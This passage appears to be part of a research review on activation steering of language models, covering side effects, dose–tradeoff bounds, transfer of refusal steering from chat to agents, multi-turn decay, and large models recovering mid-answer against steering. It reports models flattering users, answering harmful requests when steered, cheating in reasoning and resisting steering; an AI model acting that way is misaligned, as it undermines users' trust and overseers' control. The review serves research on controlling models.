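The largest side effects were on social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and on normative judgement, which covers commonsense morality and political views. Entanglement in the most affected category exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and was about 5% in the other two models, but it stayed below 2% on reasoning tests. Checking only an exam such as MMLU, as in the honesty experiments, could therefore miss the side effects that matter most for a moral agent.

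These effects also varied between models. Steering models to answer harmful requests severely damaged commonsense morality in Llama but hardly affected it in Qwen-2.5-7B. In one set-up, steering Llama away from contradicting its source material made it more willing to answer harmful requests, more biased and less moral.

Siu and colleagues limited side effects by rejecting directions that disturbed ordinary requests too much. They measured how much steering changed the model's next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, and discarded any setting that scored above 0.1. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. They also tried steering only when the model's activations resembled those for the target kind of request. For harmful requests, this conditional steering matched the effect of unfiltered steering with fewer side effects, but it worked poorly for bias.

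For methods that add a direction, they tried whole-number doses from −3 to 3 and kept the one that worked best on practice data. Their results therefore show the side effects at the chosen dose, but not how those effects grow with the dose. They also limited written answers to 64 tokens and did not test agents.

### Linear benefit and quadratic harm

A theoretical result suggests how the benefit and the cost should grow. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived a lower bound on how well steering aligns a model and an upper bound on how helpful the model remains:

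alignment ≥ tanh(a × dose + arctanh(B₀))

helpfulness ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) × c × (1 + b² × dose² / 2)]

Alignment is the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, and B₀ is its value without steering. Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question, and P₀ is its value without steering. The constants a and b set how fast the two bounds change, and c, which is between 0 and 1, allows for looseness in the second bound.

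The bounds rest on three assumptions:

- The change in the model's final layer is proportional to the dose.
- That change favours every aligned answer over every misaligned one by at least a fixed margin.
- On unrelated questions, the change acts like random noise on the most likely answers.

Under the second assumption, each unit of dose multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least a constant factor, so the probability rises roughly in a straight line before levelling off near 1. Noise raises the logits of some wrong answers and lowers those of others. These changes nearly cancel, but because probabilities depend on the exponentials of logits, the increases slightly outweigh the decreases. For a change of 0.5 each way, the average factor is (e^0.5 + e^−0.5)/2 = 1.13, close to 1 + 0.5²/2. The excess over 1 therefore grows roughly with the square of the dose.

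The proof gives half the rate stated in the first theorem, unless the constant absorbs the factor of two. This discrepancy doesn't affect the shape of the curve or a rate fitted to data.

Suppose a quarter of the model's answers are aligned without steering and it gets 80% of unrelated questions right. With a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and c = 1, and treating both bounds as exact, the results are:

| Dose | Aligned answers | Correct answers to unrelated questions |
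|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 80% |
| 1 | 48% | 79% |
| 2 | 71% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 64% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 40% |

The first unit of dose raises alignment by 23 points and lowers accuracy by about one point. Increasing the dose from 4 to 8 raises alignment by 5 points and lowers accuracy by 24.

Wolf and colleagues tested the predictions mainly on two versions of Llama 2 13B, using directions for harmfulness and racism, and the measured curves had roughly the predicted shapes. A dose of 2.5 reversed the model's typical behaviour without a large loss on exam questions. But the fitted values of a ranged from 0.5 to 3, while estimates from the model's activations were only 0.1 to 0.4. The theory therefore gives the curves' rough shape but doesn't reliably predict their values, so experimenters still need to test a range of doses.

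The second bound is also an upper limit on performance. Actual performance can fall faster than that limit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that small doses cause little loss of capability. The evidence that they do comes from the measurements.

Agents can break all three assumptions. Very large doses make the output collapse rather than change in proportion to the dose. A direction like Yap's for risk may not favour the intended behaviour. And the trait is often relevant to the task, so steering doesn't act like random noise. Chen and colleagues' tool-use direction raised accuracy, and in text games, where harmful acts can earn points, steering raised the reward in some cases and lowered it in others.

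Small losses also build up over a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task. With the constants above, a dose of 4 lowers the success rate per step only to 97.7%, but the chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake falls from 61% to 32%.

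## Whether a direction and its dose carry over from chat to agents

Researchers often choose a dose by steering single chat replies, because these are quick to generate and score. But the agent they want to control reads a longer prompt, writes in a fixed format and acts over many turns. A direction that works in chat may need a different dose in the agent, or may not work at all.

### What an agent run adds to a chat reply

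Many agents use a format called ReAct, in which the model writes a thought before each action and receives the result as an observation. The prompt has to explain this format and describe every tool. A direction built from chat replies is computed from activations on text that contains none of this.

Each turn also adds the model's own steered reply to the prompt, along with observations that the model didn't write and that may support or oppose the direction.

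Most programs that run language models store intermediate results for the tokens already processed in a key-value cache, so they don't have to compute them again for every new token. Steering changes these stored results. If the experimenter steers every token at the same dose, recomputing them gives the same numbers. But if the experimenter steers only the tokens that the model generates, a program that keeps the cache preserves the steered results, while one that reprocesses the transcript as a new prompt replaces them with unsteered ones.

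Some directions still work when the task changes. The honesty direction worked on new tests and in a game, but directions built from a model's choices in one risk game kept only 7% of their effect in another. Chen and colleagues tried their tool-use direction on six tools they hadn't used to build it. At a fixed dose of −2, it made calls to all six less likely, and for five of them it worked better than a direction of the same length built from that tool's own questions. This is good evidence of transfer between tools, but they didn't test transfer from chat to agents.

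### Refusal in chat and in an agent

The most direct comparison of chat and agents is Pinto's (2026) *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, which steered models towards refusing requests, both in plain chat and in a ReAct agent whose dummy tools always return the same results. Refusal is only loosely related to moral conduct, since a model can refuse a harmless request and an agent in a game can rob someone without being asked to.

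Each request had the same wording in both settings, but the agent prompt was three to five times as long, and only the chat prompt encouraged the model to comply. The comparison therefore doesn't fully isolate the effect of the agent format.

Pinto published a first version in July 2026, then revised and retitled it. The first version measured transfer as

ratio = (change in refusals in the agent) / (change in refusals in chat)

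Dividing steering's effect in the agent by its effect in chat gives a ratio above 1 if the agent setting amplifies steering and below 1 if it weakens steering. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B refused none of 159 requests in either setting. A dose of 24 raised its refusal rate by 25 percentage points in chat and 92.5 in the agent, a ratio of 3.7. In Llama-3.1-8B, a dose that raised the refusal rate by 22 points in chat had almost no effect in the agent, a ratio of 0.06.

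The first version's own figures suggested that the ratio depends on the dose, although that version treated it as a property of each model. When the dose for Qwen rose from 24 to 32, refusals rose by 73 points in chat and 97 in the agent, so the ratio fell to 1.3. At higher doses, Llama's ratio was about 1.

The direction seems to persist through the network. In three model families, its strength at the agent's last layer was 83% to 116% of its strength in chat. An experimenter who finds the direction at full strength in an agent's activations therefore can't tell from that how much it will change the agent's behaviour.

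### The midpoint dose

In the revision, Pinto replaced the ratio with a comparison of whole dose curves. For each model and setting, Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve with four parameters, which are its lower level, upper level, steepness and midpoint. The midpoint dose is the dose at which the curve has covered half the distance between its two levels. Pinto's measure of transfer is the difference

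shift = midpoint in the agent − midpoint in chat

| Model | Chat midpoint | Agent midpoint | Shift (95% interval) | Agent midpoint / chat midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.01 (0.78 to 1.27) | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.4 (−13.7 to −10.9) | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.2 (−1.3 to 0.8) | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | −886 (−945 to −806) | 0.62 |

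Llama needed about a fifth more steering as an agent than in chat, while Qwen2.5-7B needed over a third less. The unit of dose differs between models, so only the last column can be compared across rows. Gemma's shift is about the same as Qwen2.5-7B's in relative terms, though it looks very large in Gemma's own units.

### How one model can seem to amplify and weaken steering

To see why the ratio depends on the dose, suppose that steering raises refusals from 0% towards 100% along the curve

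refusals = dose^k / (dose^k + midpoint^k)

where k sets the steepness. The table uses Llama's two midpoints with invented values of k, 4 in chat and 8 in the agent:

| Dose | Refusals in chat | Refusals in the agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 5% | 0.14 |
| 4.84 | 50% | 18% | 0.36 |
| 5.85 | 68% | 50% | 0.73 |
| 8 | 88% | 92% | 1.05 |

The agent setting appears to nearly cancel steering at a dose of 4 but slightly strengthen it at a dose of 8. An experiment that tested only one of these doses would miss this difference.

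The measured ratios varied even more. Across the doses Pinto tried, they ran from 0.07 to 1.11 in Llama, from 10.05 to 0.84 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.01 to 0.91 in Qwen2.5-3B. Moving to the agent setting calls for a higher dose in Llama and a lower one in Qwen, but their ratios can still be similar. Llama's was 1.00 at a dose of 9, and Qwen2.5-7B's was 1.04 at a dose of 53.

The midpoint is a better summary than the ratio, but it doesn't describe the whole curve. Pinto's test rejected the idea that the agent's curve is just the chat curve moved sideways. Multiplying every chat dose by 1.21 would align Llama's two midpoints, but might not match its behaviour at weaker or stronger doses.

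### An excluded result and a failed forecast

Pinto excluded OLMo-2-7B, which would otherwise have shown the largest increase in midpoint in Pinto's own dose units, from 16.7 in chat to 37.1 in the agent. The effect on the agent's refusals rose to 99.5 percentage points at a dose of 30, then fell to about zero at 43, where only 2 of 200 agent runs were still coherent. The fitting procedure had placed the agent's midpoint on this drop. A simpler method, which takes the dose where the measured effect first crosses 50 points, gave a shift of −3.6 instead of +20.4.

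Without OLMo, Llama is the only model that needed a higher dose in the agent, and that result depends on the highest doses, where steering no longer clearly differed from random vectors. When Pinto dropped those doses, the interval for Llama's shift included zero.

One possible explanation for the shifts is that a longer prompt makes activations larger, so the same dose becomes a smaller push. Pinto rejects this partly because it should move the midpoint in the same direction in every model, and Llama's moved the other way. The measured activation sizes also didn't account for the size of the shifts.

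Pinto also tried to predict the shift from a measurement taken before the model generates any text. The forecast looked accurate on the first models but failed on a new one, for which Pinto had committed to a prediction before testing. An earlier forecast, based on how the agent setting changes refusal without steering, had also failed. For now, experimenters have to find the agent's dose by testing the agent.

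Pinto is an independent researcher who worked alone, and the tests used custom dummy tools instead of an established agent benchmark. Pinto planned to edit the agent format to see whether the midpoint moved, but didn't run that experiment, so the cause of the shifts remains unknown. The revision is unusually open about errors, such as the first version's claim that the sign of the transfer ratio varied between models, when every estimate was positive.

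I trust the point about measurement more than the individual shifts, because it follows from the shape of the curves and would hold even if Llama's midpoint did not move.

### Steering over twenty turns

A dose that works in the first reply can fail later in the same conversation. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), researchers steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts over 20 turns while keeping the stored states from turn to turn. They chose every method's settings on the first reply, then asked a fixed series of follow-up questions that made sense only in light of the conversation so far. The table gives the share of replies that were both fluent and about the concept:

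| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 36% | 10% |
| Linear-AcT, another steering method | 52% | 37% |
| Contrastive covariance subspaces, the researchers' own method | 93% | 80% |
| System prompt, no steering | 91% | 71% |

The difference-of-means direction failed because the model started repeating itself. With the researchers' own method, the share of replies about the concept rose from 95% to 98%, so the decline came from lost fluency rather than weaker steering. With the prompt, replies stayed fluent but drifted away from the concept.

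This pattern suggests that the effects of steering accumulate, which could happen in two ways. As the output grows, later tokens draw on more steered internal states and also follow more steered text. The text alone could contribute, since repetitive text tends to produce more repetition even in an unsteered model.

Some evidence suggests that the deterioration comes from the text rather than from a growing push. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tracked how far Llama-3.3-70B's replies lay along the steering direction. Under uniform addition, this distance was large but steady across turns. It stayed steady even with the compassion direction, where repetition within replies rose more than fourfold. With the honesty direction, repetition within replies stayed below 5%. Whether the text deteriorated therefore depended on the direction or the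 kind of conversation.

Pinto's agents reprocess the whole transcript at every turn, so reusing stored states could not have caused the shifts. Pinto also tried to measure the effect of reuse by comparing 7,400 runs that reused stored states with 7,400 that recomputed them. The two sets covered 199 and 200 requests, which violated a condition Pinto had set in advance, so the comparison produced no result.

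### A bias direction in a reasoning model

Directions can also fail to carry over between closely related models. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model with the same architecture that was trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. They wrote 470 test items, each with a tempting wrong answer, on cognitive biases such as base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is).

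The researchers trained a classifier to find a direction for bias before the model starts its answer, then added that direction throughout the reply. On the three kinds of bias the models were most prone to, the ordinary Llama gave the tempting answer 69% of the time at a dose of −5 and 31% at +5. The rate fell steadily in between, and no replies were incoherent. In the reasoning model, they tried four layers. At layer 31, the rate varied by only 5 percentage points across all doses and didn't rise or fall consistently.

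The reasoning model still represented the distinction, because a classifier could detect it in the activations. The model also still had biases to correct, especially on base rates. One possible explanation is that the model forms its answer during the reasoning, so a direction found beforehand doesn't match the later states that matter. Another is that the doses were too small for this model. Liu and Sreedhar used a fixed scale and say their result doesn't rule out calibrated steering.

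Steering can still work while a model reasons. Meek and colleagues reduced cheating this way, using a direction they built from sentences in the model's reasoning. The contrast between the two studies suggests building a direction from the kind of text it will be applied to, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that this caused the different results.

### Large models that recover mid-answer

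A model can also counteract steering while the steering is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain how to do 38 everyday or technical things. During each answer, they boosted a sparse-autoencoder feature unrelated to the question, at a dose that lowered the first attempt's score to about 30 out of 100.

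In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probabilities while being steered towards body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly correct explanation, which still contained a stray reference to a law of optics. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of answers and improved after restarting in 3.8% of all answers. The four smaller models improved this way in fewer than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The counts cover only restarts that the model announced, so they miss any recovery it didn't mention. McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether size, architecture or training explains why the largest model differs.

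Recovery was most common at medium doses. Weak steering left nothing to correct, and strong steering left the model too incoherent to correct anything.

Much of the correction seems to come from the model reading its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B an off-topic opening, it tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases and nearly always succeeded. But having on-topic text to continue doesn't fully explain how the model stayed on topic afterwards while steering was still active. Answers improved about twice as much after a natural correction as they did when continuing from an on-topic opening of the same length.

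An instruction to stop and get back on track after going off-topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. Agents' prompts often include similar instructions to check their work and keep to the goal. Steering an agent with a morality direction may not trigger restarts, since a kinder plan is still on topic. It might if the agent's goal rewards harm and the steered agent starts to neglect that goal. Nobody appears to have tested this.

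### Recalibrating a morality or power-seeking direction

An experimenter can't safely apply one trait's dose correction to another. In Pinto's first version, each unit of dose of the refusal direction changed Qwen2.5-7B's log-odds of refusing 1.6 times as much in the agent as in chat. For a sycophancy direction in the same model, the ratio was 1.02 (95% interval 0.70 to 1.48), so that direction may have needed no correction. It was somewhat more effective when a tool result supported the sycophantic answer, though the interval for that increase barely excluded zero.

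The following procedure combines methods from several studies. No published study appears to have tested any of its steps on a morality or power-seeking direction, so each step includes the traits on which researchers have tried it.

1. Fix the agent's prompt, tools, action format and turn limit, and decide which tokens to steer and whether to keep stored states. Write practice tasks with a real choice, such as whether to take administrator access that the job doesn't require.
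2. Build a second direction from agent transcripts and compare it with the chat direction at equal length. Both texts in a pair should have the same request and tools and differ only in the choice. *RealControlBench* (2026) builds its pairs this way for the decision to call a tool, ask for missing details or do neither.
3. Run a full dose sweep for each direction in both settings. Pinto's rule for refusal was to use at least five doses, with the highest at least four times the lowest and the midpoint between them. Of 25 sets of doses in the first version's data that covered both settings, only one met this rule.
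4. Fit the midpoints, then check them against the raw results and the share of coherent runs. Pinto's excluded OLMo result, also for refusal, shows what this check can catch.
5. Choose the working dose on agent tasks, not in chat. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), researchers reused a tool-call direction in new domains after setting its size on separate examples from each domain. In other tests, they kept the size fixed and the direction still worked, so recalibration may sometimes prove unnecessary.
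6. Run the agent for as many turns as it will have in use, and score early, middle and late choices separately. Researchers have followed steering over many turns for general concepts, honesty and compassion, but mostly in conversations without tools.
7. Change the situation partway through a run. *RealControlBench* supplies a missing tool after the agent has rightly declined to act, and the agent should then call it. Similarly, an agent steered away from power-seeking should decline access that it doesn't need, but use that access once the user grants it for a task that requires it.

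The experimenter should repeat the dose sweep after changing the model, the prompt format or the tools. In a sweep of a morality direction, the experimenter has to score the agent's choices as well as its statements.
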